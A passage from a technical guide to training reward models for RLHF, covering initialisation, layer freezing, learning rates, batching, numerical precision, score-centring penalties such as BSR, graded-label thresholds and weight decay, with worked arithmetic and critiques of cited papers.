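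For language, Huang and colleagues started each reward model from a model they had already fine-tuned to write summaries. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) reports only slight differences between starting weights, so others may do about as well. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the reward models' validation accuracy rose with size from 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, and so did the quality of the policies' summaries. But the policies grew along with the reward models, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the better summaries.

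InstructGPT, by contrast, paired policies of up to 175 billion parameters with a reward model of 6 billion. Ouyang and colleagues chose the smaller model because it saved a lot of compute and because training at 175 billion "could be unstable", which made the larger model less suitable for initialising PPO's critic. Neither reason implies that the smaller model judged outputs better. Later developers used larger reward models, and Pan compares her networks with one of 70 billion parameters. According to *RLHF Deciphered*, small reward models are easier to train and larger ones agree better with people, but very large ones can be unstable and overfit.

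### The output layer

Huang and colleagues draw the initial weights of the new last layer from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in the hidden state. They took the formula from *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, which misprints it as $1/(d+1)$ but uses the square root in its code. For a hidden state of 1,024 entries, the correct standard deviation is 0.031. The misprinted formula gives 0.001, which would make all the initial scores 32 times smaller. With the square root, the weight vector has a length of about 1 at any $d$, which is the initial length that Hong and colleagues reported.

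The loss on the first batch is a quick check on the scale of the output layer's initial weights. It should be close to 0.69, and a much higher value suggests that the weights are too large. For example, if half of the untrained network's margins are +3 and half are −3, the loss is 1.55, and the first updates must undo these random margins.

Starting the last layer's weights $w$ at zero causes the opposite problem. The gradient that reaches the preferred output's hidden state is $-\sigma(-m)\,w$, so the layers below learn nothing from the first update. The last layer then grows slowly. At the settings Huang and colleagues used, no weight can move much more than 0.0044, so a vector of 1,024 zeros could reach a length of about 0.14 by the end of training. The loss would probably stay near 0.69 for a long time.

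The same arithmetic suggests why Hong and colleagues saw so little change in the last layer. A weight that starts around 0.031 and moves by at most 0.0044 keeps most of its random initial value. The rest of the network has to learn hidden states that suit a direction set by the seed, which may be one reason seeds have such a lasting effect.

The code can also read the score at the wrong token without anyone noticing. In one summary from Huang and colleagues, the 1-billion-parameter model's score is −1.83 at the word "alone", 0.24 at the question mark after it and 0.65 at the end-of-text marker. Training uses only the last of these scores. Their code finds the marker by looking one position before the first padding token (filler that makes all the texts in a batch equally long). If the end-of-text marker is also used as padding, the code reads the score one token too early. They recommend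 a separate padding token anyway, because a policy trained with a shared one may never learn to stop writing.

### Which layers to train

Training every layer gives the network the most freedom to fit the comparisons, including the wrong ones. Freezing the early layers keeps the general knowledge of language they acquired in pretraining. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) are a third option: they freeze a weight matrix $W$ and train two thin matrices whose product is added to it,

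$$W' = W + BA$$

The rank is the shared inner dimension of $B$ and $A$. If $W$ is 1,024 by 1,024 and the rank is 128, there are 262,144 trainable weights instead of about a million. DoRA refines this method by splitting $W$ into magnitudes and directions and using the low-rank update for the directions.

Training only the last layer prevents the network from forming features that pretraining didn't supply. With plenty of comparisons, its training and validation losses level off together, not far below 0.69. When every layer is trainable and there are few comparisons, the two losses separate early in training.

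*Tiny Reward Models* combines freezing and adapters in very small networks. Pan used ModernBERT, an encoder that reads text in both directions and learns in pretraining to fill in masked words. The prompt contains an instruction such as "Which response is safer?", the two answers labelled 0 and 1, and the sentence "The better option is choice", followed by a masked word. Pan trained the model to fill in the correct number. She also tried the usual output layer on top of the hidden states, and a version with a label on every token. She reports that the fill-in format did far better than both, but gives no figures for these alternatives.

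She trained one specialist reward model for each of three domains, plus one model on all the data. The figures are the percentage of RewardBench pairs that each model ranked correctly.

| Model | Chat | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists, 400 million | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 |
| Specialists, 150 million | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 |
| One model for all three, 400 million | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 |
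| OpenAssistant DeBERTa, 400 million | 82.8 | 38.5 | 73.4 |
| Llama3-SteerLM, 70 billion | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 |

The reasoning result is strong for a network of this size. Only the reasoning specialists used DoRA, at rank 128, and Pan says it clearly beat full fine-tuning there. She left ablations (runs that remove one component at a time) to future work, so how much each component contributed is unknown. The best number of frozen layers follows no pattern. For chat, it was 26 of the 28 layers in the larger encoder but only 2 of the 22 in the smaller one. For reasoning, it was 12 in the larger encoder and 17 in the smaller. Pan doesn't say which data she used to search for these settings, and if it was RewardBench itself, the scores are somewhat inflated.

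Performance is weakest on conversation, where the larger specialist scored below another reward model of the same size, even though Pan trained it on about 180,000 chat pairs, more than three times as many as for reasoning. She suspects that good conversational comparisons are scarce and that large language models benefit from earlier fine-tuning on conversation. One pass over conversational data before the reward training raised the chat score to 83.9, which supports the second explanation. Averaging the specialists' weights did not produce a model that was good at everything.

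These networks also do less than a normal reward model, because they take both answers together and don't score either one individually. Models on RewardBench normally score each answer separately, so the results are not directly comparable with those of other models, as Pan acknowledges. Picking the best of 16 answers would take 15 comparisons in a knockout, or 120 to compare every pair. Reinforcement learning would need another step to turn comparisons into rewards. Pan reports no test of whether swapping the two answers changes the choice, which would be worth checking before using the networks for either purpose.

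### Learning rate

If the learning rate is too low, the loss falls slowly from 0.69 and is still falling when training ends, with the training and validation curves close together. If the rate is too high, the loss jumps around, or returns to 0.69 and stays there because the network gives every output nearly the same score.

For pretrained models, a fairly wide range of learning rates seems to work. Ouyang and colleagues found that their results were not very sensitive to the learning rate. Huang and colleagues used $3\times10^{-6}$ without any search for all three model sizes and four seeds, and for the policies as well. This is a third of the rate Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT, but Huang and colleagues made 1,451 updates instead of about 516, so the weights could move almost as far. When the batch size or the amount of data changes, the product of the learning rate and the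 number of updates is a better starting point than the rate alone, but only a starting point, because it varies by a factor of 40 across Pan's models.

When two learning rates reach equal accuracy, the higher one may spread the scores more widely, which weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward. Huang and colleagues plot the raw scores of the preferred summaries next to the loss and accuracy, which takes no extra effort and shows the difference in spread.

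### Batches and passes

For InstructGPT, labellers ranked between 4 and 9 answers to each prompt. A ranking of 9 answers yields 36 comparisons, and every answer takes part in 8 of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons into one data set, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because one pass meant up to eight separate updates on the same answer. They therefore put all the comparisons from a prompt into the same batch and averaged their losses:

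$$L = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Here $K$ is the number of answers ranked. Dividing by the number of pairs stops a prompt with 9 answers from counting six times as much as a prompt with 4. The network also processes each answer only once per pass. The paper reports much better validation accuracy and loss but gives no numbers. A batch of 64 prompts can hold up to 2,304 comparisons.

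Huang and colleagues' data come as pairs, so they simply put 64 pairs in each batch. Grouping matters wherever the same output appears in several comparisons, including in control tasks. In the jet experiments, 1,000 comparisons covered 200 flights, so each flight appeared in ten comparisons on average.

Very small batches make the curves hard to read. At a true accuracy of 70%, the accuracy measured on a batch of 32 pairs has a standard error of 8 points, so large jumps may be noise. With 256 pairs, the standard error falls to 3 points. But with 700 comparisons, batches of 256 allow only three updates per pass, and a single pass would barely change the network's weights.

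All three language recipes make one pass over the training data. Ouyang and colleagues found that training was sensitive to the number of passes but not to the learning rate, and their model tended to overfit after the first pass. A sudden drop in training loss at the start of the second pass, with no matching drop in validation loss, is a typical sign that the network has memorised pairs. If both losses are still falling at the end of the first pass, a second pass would probably help.

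Reward networks for control tasks need many more passes over the data. Metz and colleagues allow up to 100 and stop after five in a row without improvement on validation data. After every flight, Bewley and colleagues train on 100 random batches drawn from all the comparisons collected so far. By the end, the network has therefore trained roughly 1,600 times on a comparison from the twentieth flight and about three times on one from the last. This did no visible harm with error-free labels, but with human labels the network would have far more chances to memorise early mistakes than late ones.

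### Numerical precision

Huang and colleagues trained in mixed precision with bf16, a 16-bit number format that covers the same range as 32-bit numbers but keeps only two to three significant digits. Near 0.03, the typical size of a last-layer weight in the earlier example, neighbouring bf16 numbers are 0.00012 apart. An update of 0.000003 is 40 times smaller than that gap, so rounding would erase it every time. Mixed precision avoids this by applying updates to a 32-bit copy of the weights. Storing the weights only in bf16 may leave the loss curve nearly flat, which is easy to mistake for the effect of a learning rate that is too low.

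Rounding in bf16 also affects scores. Between 16 and 32, bf16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so if the offset has drifted to 20, two answers whose scores differ by 0.05 may come out equal. Repeated exact ties are a sign of this problem. Computing the last layer and the loss in 32 bits prevents it and adds almost no overhead. Running everything in 32 bits is also safe, but takes about twice the memory for a language model. Control networks are so small that there is no reason to use lower precision. Policy training has other numerical problems.

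### Small models as prompted judges

Asking a small language model with no reward training which answer is better would avoid all these choices, but the results are poor. In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) report a 41% loss of performance for judges of 8 billion parameters or fewer, based on the leaderboard of RewardBench2, where the task is to pick the best of four answers. They also tested 13 such models, from 270 million parameters up. On average, the models picked the best answer 17.3% of the time when rating answers one at a time, 19.7% when comparing them in pairs, and 21.0% when ranking all four together. Random choice gives 25%, and averages below that suggest that tied ratings or unusable replies added to the poor judgement.

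The alternative, FLIP, gives the model only the answer and has it guess the instruction that probably produced it. The reward is the F1 score, which measures the word overlap between the guess and the real instruction. If the guess has 10 words, the instruction has 8 and they share 6, then 60% of the guess's words match and they cover 75% of the instruction. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 0.67. An off-topic answer leads to a wrong guess and so gets a low reward.

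FLIP averaged 34.5%, but nearly all of the gain came from spotting off-topic answers, where it reached 59.6%. It scored 27.9% on factual accuracy, 27.2% on mathematics and 23.3% on following precise instructions, all close to chance. It also can't reward a justified refusal, because a good refusal doesn't answer the instruction.

Wang and colleagues did train policies on these rewards, using GRPO, which, like RLOO, compares several answers to the same prompt. Their 7-billion-parameter policy started at an average of 62.3 on five benchmarks. It reached 63.5 with a 1.7-billion-parameter model as the judge and 64.6 when the same model used FLIP. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the scores were 64.1 and 64.9. FLIP is an option for someone with no preference data to train on, but the main comparison left out trained reward models, so there is little reason yet to prefer FLIP to a trained network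 of the same size.

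## Keeping the offset and scale of the scores in bounds

The Bradley-Terry loss does not limit the offset or scale of the scores, so practitioners often add a penalty on the scores. These penalties have similar names and formulas, but most fix the offset and leave the scale free.

Whether the offset or the scale needs fixing depends on how the scores will be used. The offset makes no difference to best-of-n or RLOO, but it matters for a PPO critic, which has to learn it, and for control tasks in which episodes can end early. It also affects rounding in bf16. The scale matters whenever there is a KL penalty, because it changes the effective strength of $\beta$.

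### Three penalties compared

It helps to describe a pair by its midpoint $c$ and its margin $m$, so that the preferred output scores $c + m/2$ and the rejected one $c - m/2$. For a batch $B$ of pairs, the three penalties are

$$\text{pair sum: } (r_+ + r_-)^2 = 4c^2$$

$$\text{batch mean: } \Big(\frac{1}{2|B|}\sum_{i \in B} (r_{i,+} + r_{i,-})\Big)^2 = \Big(\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} c_i\Big)^2$$

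$$\text{squared scores: } r_+^2 + r_-^2 = 2c^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}m^2$$

The margin appears only in the squared-score penalty. The table gives each penalty's value on three made-up batches. Penalties defined per pair are averaged over the pairs.

| Penalty | Every pair scores 100 and −100 | Every pair scores 11 and 9 | Half the pairs score 11 and 9, half −9 and −11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair sum | 0 | 400 | 400 |
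| Batch mean | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Squared scores | 20,000 | 202 | 202 |

The pair-sum and batch-mean penalties constrain the offset of the scores but not their scale, so scores of 100 and −100 incur no penalty under either. The pair-sum penalty pulls the midpoint of every pair towards zero, whereas the batch-mean penalty pulls only the average of the midpoints towards zero, so one prompt's midpoint can be 10 and another's −10.

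The derivatives lead to the same conclusion. The pair-sum penalty has the derivative $2(r_+ + r_-)$ with respect to both scores, so it shifts them equally and does not change the margin. For every score in the batch, the derivative of the batch-mean penalty is the batch mean divided by $|B|$. The squared-score penalty has the derivative $2r_+$ for one score and $2r_-$ for the other, so it pulls each towards zero in proportion to its size.

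Now take a single pair that the network can separate as widely as it likes, and add the squared-score penalty with weight $\lambda$. The total is lowest when the midpoint is zero and

$$\sigma(-m) = \lambda m$$

The left side is the Bradley-Terry loss's push towards a larger margin, and the right side is the penalty's pull towards a smaller one. With $\lambda = 0.01$ they balance at a margin of about 3.4, with scores of 1.7 and −1.7, and the model gives the preferred output a probability of 0.97. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the margin settles at 1.6, and with $\lambda = 0.001$ at 5.2. A hundredfold change in the weight changes the margin only about threefold, so a rough choice of weight is enough to stop the margin growing, but not to keep $\beta$ comparable between reward models. Raising the weight from 0.001 to 0.01 shrinks the margin by about a third, which has the same effect on the policy as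 raising $\beta$ by half.

The weight of a pair-sum or batch-mean penalty matters less, because changing the offset does not change the Bradley-Terry loss. Even a small weight will centre the scores if training lasts long enough.

### The centring option in common libraries

The reward trainer in TRL, a widely used library for training language models with reinforcement learning, has an option for centring the scores. According to *Reward Modeling*, Hugging Face's guide to the trainer, this option adds the square of the sum of a pair's two scores to the loss. It is off by default, and the recommended weight is 0.01. According to the guide, the idea comes from Eisenstein and colleagues, who compared reward models differing only in their seeds. EasyDeL, another training library, has an option of the same name with a default weight of 0.1.

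On data where each output appears in one pair, this option fixes the offset and does nothing about the scale. It becomes a scale penalty when outputs appear in several pairs. Suppose A beats B and B beats C. If A and B sum to zero and A scores higher, B must be negative. If B and C sum to zero and B scores higher, B must be positive. The network cannot satisfy both, so it can only lower the penalty by shrinking the scores. For $K$ answers to one prompt, compared in every possible pair, the penalties add up to

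$$\sum_{i<j}(r_i + r_j)^2 = (K-2)\sum_i r_i^2 + \Big(\sum_i r_i\Big)^2$$

With two answers, the first term is zero. With four answers scoring 3, 1, −1 and −3, the offset is already zero, but the spread alone produces a penalty of 40. The same setting therefore affects rankings like those collected for InstructGPT differently from a data set of separate pairs, and switching from one kind of data to the other is likely to change the scale of the scores.

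The guide also covers an option that has the opposite effect and widens the margins. It subtracts a fixed amount from the margin inside the loss, usually more for pairs that annotators labelled as clearly different. Afsharrad and colleagues list the amounts tried for Llama 2 as 3, 2, 1 and 0, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better". With 3 subtracted, the loss on a "significantly better" pair is still 0.69 at a margin of 3. Under a squared-score penalty with weight 0.01, the margin for such a pair would settle at 5.8 instead of 3.4. Without a penalty, it would keep growing as before.

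In control tasks, penalising the square of a clip's total score limits the margin between clips but not the scores of single steps, since +50 at one step and −50 at the next cancel out. The policy receives a score at each step, so a penalty meant to limit those scores should apply to each one. Centring the scores so that the average step scores zero is only a convention, and another offset may suit the task better where episodes can end early.

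### Hong and colleagues' account of why scores spread

The most detailed study of such a penalty in small language models is the one by Hong and colleagues, whose finding that the last layer's weights keep a length of about 1 came up earlier. They start by splitting a score into two lengths and an angle:

$$r = \|w\|\,\|h\|\cos\psi$$

Here $w$ is the last layer's weight vector, $h$ is the hidden state and $\psi$ is the angle between them. The margin has the same form, with $h_+ - h_-$ in place of $h$. Since $\|w\|$ hardly changes, the margin can grow only if the two hidden states move further apart or their difference turns towards $w$. The growth in distance mentioned earlier was uneven and left a long tail of pairs whose hidden states were very far apart.

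Hong and colleagues conclude that excessive variation in the lengths of the hidden states is the main cause of over-optimisation, which they define as accuracy rising on familiar data while stalling or falling on new data. They took this idea from work on classifiers that become over-confident as their raw outputs grow. But the spread of the hidden states' lengths differs from the distance between two hidden states, because two vectors of equal length can point in opposite directions.

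The reported measurements make the length of the hidden state an unlikely direct cause. The plots show lengths between roughly 174 and 186 for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and between 90.75 and 92.75 for the Llama model of the same size. At a fixed angle, going from one end of the range to the other changes a score of 3 by only 0.2 for Qwen and 0.07 for Llama. Both families rescale the hidden state just before the last layer, which probably explains the narrow ranges. Most of the spread in scores must then come from the angle. The lengths may still be a useful sign that a model is processing new data differently from its training data.

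The paper's remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR), adds a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss. As printed, the penalty is the square of the batch's mean score, with a weight of 0.001 in the main experiments. The paper compares BSR with three other losses.

The hinge loss, $\max(0,\, k - m)$, is zero once a pair's margin $m$ reaches a chosen value $k$, so training on that pair no longer increases the margin. The loss does not reduce a margin that already exceeds $k$, and it does not constrain the offset of the scores.

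The normalised loss divides the margin by the combined size of the two scores:

$$L = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{r_+ - r_-}{\sqrt{r_+^2 + r_-^2}}\right)$$

Multiplying both scores by the same positive number leaves this loss unchanged, so scaling up the scores does not reduce it. But the fraction can never exceed $\sqrt{2}$, so the loss cannot fall below 0.22, a minimum it reaches only when the two scores are exact opposites. The loss now also depends on the offset. Scores of 1.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.43, while 11.5 and 10.5 have a loss of 0.66, although the margin is the same. In effect, the loss pushes the scores of preferred answers above zero and those of rejected answers below it, even though a comparison between two good answers gives no reason to separate them this way.

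The last comparison method deliberately makes the scores grow more in magnitude. It adds $-\log\sigma(r_+) - \log\sigma(-r_-)$ to the Bradley-Terry loss, and these terms separately push the scores of preferred answers up and those of rejected answers down. If large scores are harmful, this method should do worse than plain Bradley-Terry.

### Four tests of generalisation

Hong and colleagues trained reward models on 51,200 prompts from UltraFeedback, a data set with four answers per prompt, generated by 17 language models. They used a gold model, ArmoRM, to label which of two randomly chosen answers was better. The reward models were Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters and Qwen models of 1.5 and 3 billion, each trained with four seeds.

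The tests varied the prompts and the source of the answers separately. The easiest test used the two leftover answers to each training prompt. Another used new prompts with answers from the same pool of models. A third used the training prompts with answers from four language models outside the pool, and the hardest used new prompts with answers from those four models. The hardest test comes closest to policy training, where the reward model scores text from a model that wrote none of the reward model's training data.

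The measure is accuracy on the easiest test and Kendall's τ on the others. Kendall's τ is the share of answer pairs that the reward model ranks the same way as the gold model, minus the share it ranks the opposite way. A τ of 0.6 means that 80% of pairs are in the right order. Each cell shows the result for plain Bradley-Terry, then for BSR.

| Reward model | Familiar prompts and models (accuracy) | New prompts (τ) | New answer models (τ) | Both new (τ) |
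|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | 0.813, 0.813 | 0.616, 0.620 | 0.512, 0.525 | 0.507, 0.521 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 0.842, 0.842 | 0.684, 0.685 | 0.560, 0.562 | 0.557, 0.557 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 0.848, 0.849 | 0.679, 0.702 | 0.620, 0.640 | 0.609, 0.631 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 0.850, 0.854 | 0.705, 0.720 | 0.592, 0.599 | 0.587, 0.611 |

BSR is ahead in 15 of the 16 comparisons. The exception is the 1-billion-parameter model on the easiest test, where plain Bradley-Terry leads by 0.0002. But the gains are modest. The largest in the hardest test, 0.024 for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, means 1.2 more pairs in every hundred are ordered correctly. The results table gives no spread across seeds, and differences as small as the 0.0007 for the smaller Qwen model in the same test could easily be noise.

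In both families, BSR also improved the larger model more than the smaller one on all four tests, so it helped least in the networks where a simple fix would be most useful. Two sizes per family are too few to establish a trend or to support extrapolation to networks of 100 million parameters or to control tasks.

The other losses did worse. The normalised loss scored below plain Bradley-Terry in every comparison, by 0.06 to 0.11 on the hardest test. Hong and colleagues infer that the length of the hidden state carries information that a reward model needs. But this loss normalises by the scores, not by the hidden states, so side effects of the formula are an equally good explanation. The margin-boosting loss also scored below plain Bradley-Terry in every comparison, by 0.01 to 0.04 on the hardest test. This supports the view that large scores do harm, and suggests that anchoring the scores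 around zero is not enough, because this loss does that too. The hinge loss beat plain Bradley-Terry in 5 of the 16 comparisons, all with Llama models, and never by more than 0.007.

All these differences are small compared with the effect of unfamiliar answers. With plain Bradley-Terry, τ for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 0.705 on new prompts to 0.587 when the answers also came from new models, a drop five times as large as the gain from BSR. Collecting training answers from a wider range of models may therefore help a small reward model more than any penalty on its scores, and Hong and colleagues themselves stress the need for that variety.

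### What happened to the policies

To test whether the difference carried over to the trained policy, Hong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy by RLOO against each of the two 3-billion-parameter Qwen reward models, with $\beta = 0.05$ and two sampled answers per prompt. The score used for training kept rising in both runs. The gold score stagnated in the second half of training with the plain reward model but kept rising with the BSR model. With the plain model, there was also a large jump in KL divergence before the reward began to climb, while the BSR run progressed smoothly.

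This is the most relevant result for small reward models, because the two networks differed only in their loss. RLOO removes the offset, so the offset can't explain the improvement. The scale doesn't seem to have changed much either, since the average score rose by roughly 2 in the plain run (from about 1 to 3) and by about 1.75 in the BSR run (from about −0.75 to 1). The most likely cause is therefore a difference in how the two models rank the policy's answers. However, the gold model was the same ArmoRM that had labelled the training pairs, so the result concerns agreement with ArmoRM rather than with people.

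Hong and colleagues also tested reward models of 8 billion parameters, well above the small range. They trained theirs with BSR on the Skywork preference data and used Skywork's own published model as the plain Bradley-Terry baseline. They then trained the 1.5-billion-parameter policy against each reward model and evaluated it on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares a policy's answers with those of a reference model. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

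| Policy | Length-controlled win rate | Mean answer length |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLOO | 2.59% | 2,247 |
| RLOO, plain Bradley-Terry | 8.41% | 2,180 |
| RLOO, BSR with weight 0.001 | 9.02% | 1,337 |

In the abstract of their published paper, Hong and colleagues describe this as a 7% increase in win rate. The 7% is relative, and the absolute difference is 0.6 percentage points. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 9% has a standard error of about one percentage point, and the two reward models may well be equally good by this measure.

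The drop in length is much too large to be noise, and the BSR model must have rewarded length less. A stronger KL penalty doesn't explain the drop, although the penalty may have been stronger with BSR. The average score rose by about 6 during the plain run, from −11 to −5, and by only about 2 in the BSR run. If those rises reflect the scale of the two models' scores, the same $\beta$ of 0.05 was in effect three times as strong with BSR. But a stronger penalty would have held the policy closer to its starting point, and it would have kept writing answers of about 2,250 rather than 1,337.

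Results on RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, are consistent with this interpretation. The benchmark provides each correct and incorrect answer in several styles, from short and plain to long and formatted. A hard example pairs a plainer correct answer with a more elaborate incorrect one, and an easy example does the reverse.

| Weight of the BSR penalty | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
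|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Skywork's model) | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

The penalty left overall accuracy about the same but reduced the influence of style on the model's choices, narrowing the accuracy gap between easy and hard pairs from 41 points to 26. Accuracy on normal pairs, where the styles match, fell slightly. A better grasp of content should have raised it, so the drop is evidence against Hong and colleagues' view that the gain on hard pairs shows a better grasp of subtle differences. Losing accuracy on easy pairs to gain it on hard ones may still be worthwhile. Hong and colleagues cite RM-Bench's finding that accuracy on hard pairs is the best predictor of how a policy turns out, while accuracy on easy pairs hardly predicts it.

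The baseline is Skywork's published model, so differences in training recipe could explain some of the contrast. This is a minor concern on RM-Bench, because the model with a weight of only 0.0001 scores almost the same as Skywork's, and the trend continues across the three models that Hong and colleagues trained themselves. It is a greater concern for the policies, because only one BSR model was used to train a policy.

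Effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions a set of hidden states occupies, also changed more for Skywork's model. It rose from 23.3 on the training data to 33.8 on RM-Bench, while the BSR model's stayed between 33 and 34. The researchers interpret the rise as a sign of overfitting. The comparison includes no matched run without the penalty, so the training recipe could explain the difference.

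### The printed penalty and the stated gradient

Hong and colleagues explain the success of BSR by saying that it penalises outliers, meaning scores that are far from zero in either direction. The penalty they print does not do this. For output $j$ of pair $i$, its derivative with respect to the hidden state is

$$\frac{\bar r}{|B|}\, w$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean score of the batch. The paper instead states

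$$\frac{r_{ij}}{|B|}\, w$$

with the output's own score in place of the mean. That is the gradient of a different penalty, the average of the squared scores, which one gets by squaring each score before averaging instead of after.

Suppose a batch consists of two pairs, one scoring 6 and 2 and the other −1 and −5, so the batch mean is 0.5. The printed penalty has a derivative of 0.25 with respect to each score, so it pushes all four down equally and, to a first approximation, changes neither margin. The stated formula gives derivatives of 3, 1, −0.5 and −2.5, which pull every score towards zero, most strongly for the scores furthest from it, so both margins shrink. If the batch mean were zero, the printed penalty would have no effect, however extreme the scores.

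Random batches change this conclusion only slightly. Because the batch mean fluctuates, the penalty as printed also acts, on average, on the variance of the pairs' midpoints divided by the batch size of 128 pairs, but it still doesn't depend on the margins.

The outlier explanation therefore holds only if the experiments used squared scores. Even then, the penalty is weak at a weight of 0.001. A separable pair would settle at a margin of 5.8. At a margin of 3, the penalty's gradient is only a thirtieth of the Bradley-Terry loss's gradient in magnitude, while at a margin of 10 it is about a hundred times larger. The penalty would therefore barely affect ordinary pairs but would limit the extreme ones, as the paper claims.

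The measurements give some hints about which version ran. Raising the weight from 0.0001 to 0.01 changed accuracy on hard pairs by almost 8 points. It is not obvious how a penalty on the offset alone could reorder so many pairs, but a penalty on squared scores could do so by limiting the margins that the model builds on conspicuous features such as length. The narrower spread of hidden-state lengths under BSR is also weak evidence for the squared-score penalty. In the 3-billion-parameter policy runs, the offset moved close to zero and the scale hardly changed, but either version could produce that result at that weight.

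In the published abstract, Hong and colleagues say that BSR both centres the sum of the rewards in each batch and constrains abnormally large rewards, but only the centring follows from the printed formula. It's worth checking the loss in the code released with the paper before trying to reproduce the results.

This affects what a reader should implement, but not the comparisons between trained models, which are empirical. A batch-mean penalty written from the printed formula will centre the scores, but there is no theoretical reason to expect it to improve a policy trained by RLOO. Penalising the squared scores explicitly would limit the margins, and also takes one line of code.

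Any such penalty applies only to outputs in the training data, so a policy can still find an output to which the network gives a very high score, such as 50. Later sections cover two other ways to limit the scale: label smoothing, which gives each pair a finite optimal margin, and rescaling the scores after training.

### Graded labels and thresholds that grow

Graded labels offer a different way to anchor the scale, through the thresholds between grades. A model trained with the losses of Afsharrad and colleagues learns these thresholds along with the scores. Suppose the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and a pair labelled "slightly better" belongs between 0.5 and 1.5. A margin of 1 puts the pair in the middle of its interval, but their probabilistic loss is still 1.41 because the model gives that grade a probability of only 0.24. Multiplying the margin and the thresholds by 10 keeps the pair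 in the middle but reduces the loss to 0.013.

This is the unbounded growth that their theorem predicts when every training pair lies inside its correct interval. A single misplaced pair is enough to limit the growth. If the pair in the example had a margin of 2, just above its interval, multiplying by 10 would raise its loss from 1.6 to 5.0. The loss on misplaced pairs grows in proportion to the multiplier, so further scaling eventually stops reducing the total loss.

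To prevent the growth, Afsharrad and colleagues add $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared thresholds to the loss. This penalty restrains the scores indirectly, because the score difference of a pair with a middle grade has to stay between two thresholds that can no longer move far.

They tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, again outside the small range, with penalty weights of 0, 0.1 and 1. Without the penalty, the thresholds and the scores kept growing throughout training. With a weight of 1, the thresholds settled within the first 100,000 steps. With a weight of 0.1, they settled only after several abrupt jumps between stable phases. Scores were unreliable during the jumps, so they excluded checkpoints from those periods when choosing a model. In both penalised runs, the scores on training data levelled off at around 0 to 2 for preferred answers and −2 to −4 for rejected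 ones.

Afsharrad and colleagues take the growth in the unpenalised run as confirmation of the theorem. The growth is consistent with the theorem but doesn't quite test it. The theorem's condition probably did not hold, since only about 85% of the training pairs ended up in their correct intervals with the same model and data. Growth over a finite run would also occur if the best scale were large but finite.

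The penalty also doesn't guarantee a finite solution, as they claim it does, because the interval for the strongest grade has no upper limit. For a pair labelled "significantly better", the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-(m - \zeta)})$, where $\zeta$ is the highest threshold. This is the Bradley-Terry loss with the margin shifted, and it keeps falling as the margin grows. A flexible enough network could keep the margins of the middle grades within their intervals while increasing those of the strongest pairs without limit. The scores did stay bounded in the experiments, but the penalty would do little to bound them on a data set in which most labels are extreme. A squared-score penalty would still limit the scores in that case.

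Afsharrad and colleagues also report smaller errors. On RewardBench, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with plain Bradley-Terry ranked 433 pairs wrongly, by an average margin of 3.8 and by about 20 in the worst cases. With their loss and its threshold penalty, there were 282 errors with an average margin of 0.5, none above 2.5. The model ranked more pairs correctly, though the graded labels used by their loss may have contributed. The smaller margins are harder to interpret, because dividing the plain model's scores by a constant would also have shrunk its errors without improving its ranking. Raising $\beta$ would have the same effect on a policy trained with a KL penalty. They used a single seed and trained no policies, so we don't know whether any benefit would remain after tuning $\beta$ separately for each reward model.

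## Limiting overfitting: weight decay, dropout, early stopping and auxiliary losses

A penalty on the scores limits their size, but a network can still memorise wrong or uninformative labels while its scores stay small. The remedies for this memorisation act on the network itself. Weight decay shrinks its weights, dropout adds noise to its activations, early stopping ends training before the network has fitted every pair, and an auxiliary loss trains its hidden states on a second task.

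### Weight decay

Weight decay, also called L2 regularisation, adds $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. In a reward network, this penalises large scores. For example, the robot network of Christiano and colleagues has two hidden layers and an output layer, so (ignoring biases) multiplying every weight by 1.26 doubles the scores and raises the penalty by 59%. Weight decay also pulls towards zero any weights that the comparisons leave undetermined, which reduces the differences between networks trained from different seeds.

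Weight decay can harm a pretrained language model because it pulls weights towards zero rather than towards their pretrained values. Strong decay would therefore erase what the model learned in pretraining.

The weight decay in many published recipes has almost no effect. AdamW multiplies every weight by $1-\eta\delta$ at each update, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\delta$ the decay coefficient. Over $T$ updates, decay alone therefore multiplies a weight by about $e^{-\delta\eta T}$. Metz and colleagues use $\delta = 0.01$ and $\eta T$ of at most about 0.08, so decay alone would remove less than 0.1% of a weight's value. In Pan's recipe, it would remove about a millionth.

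The same setting has a very different effect in ordinary Adam, which adds the decay term to the gradient before rescaling. A weight that receives no other gradient then moves towards zero by roughly the learning rate at every update, almost regardless of $\delta$. Over the same run it could move by 0.08, enough to reduce a typical initial weight in a layer of 256 units to zero. So it's worth checking which version of Adam a library uses before copying a coefficient.

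### The 2017 procedure

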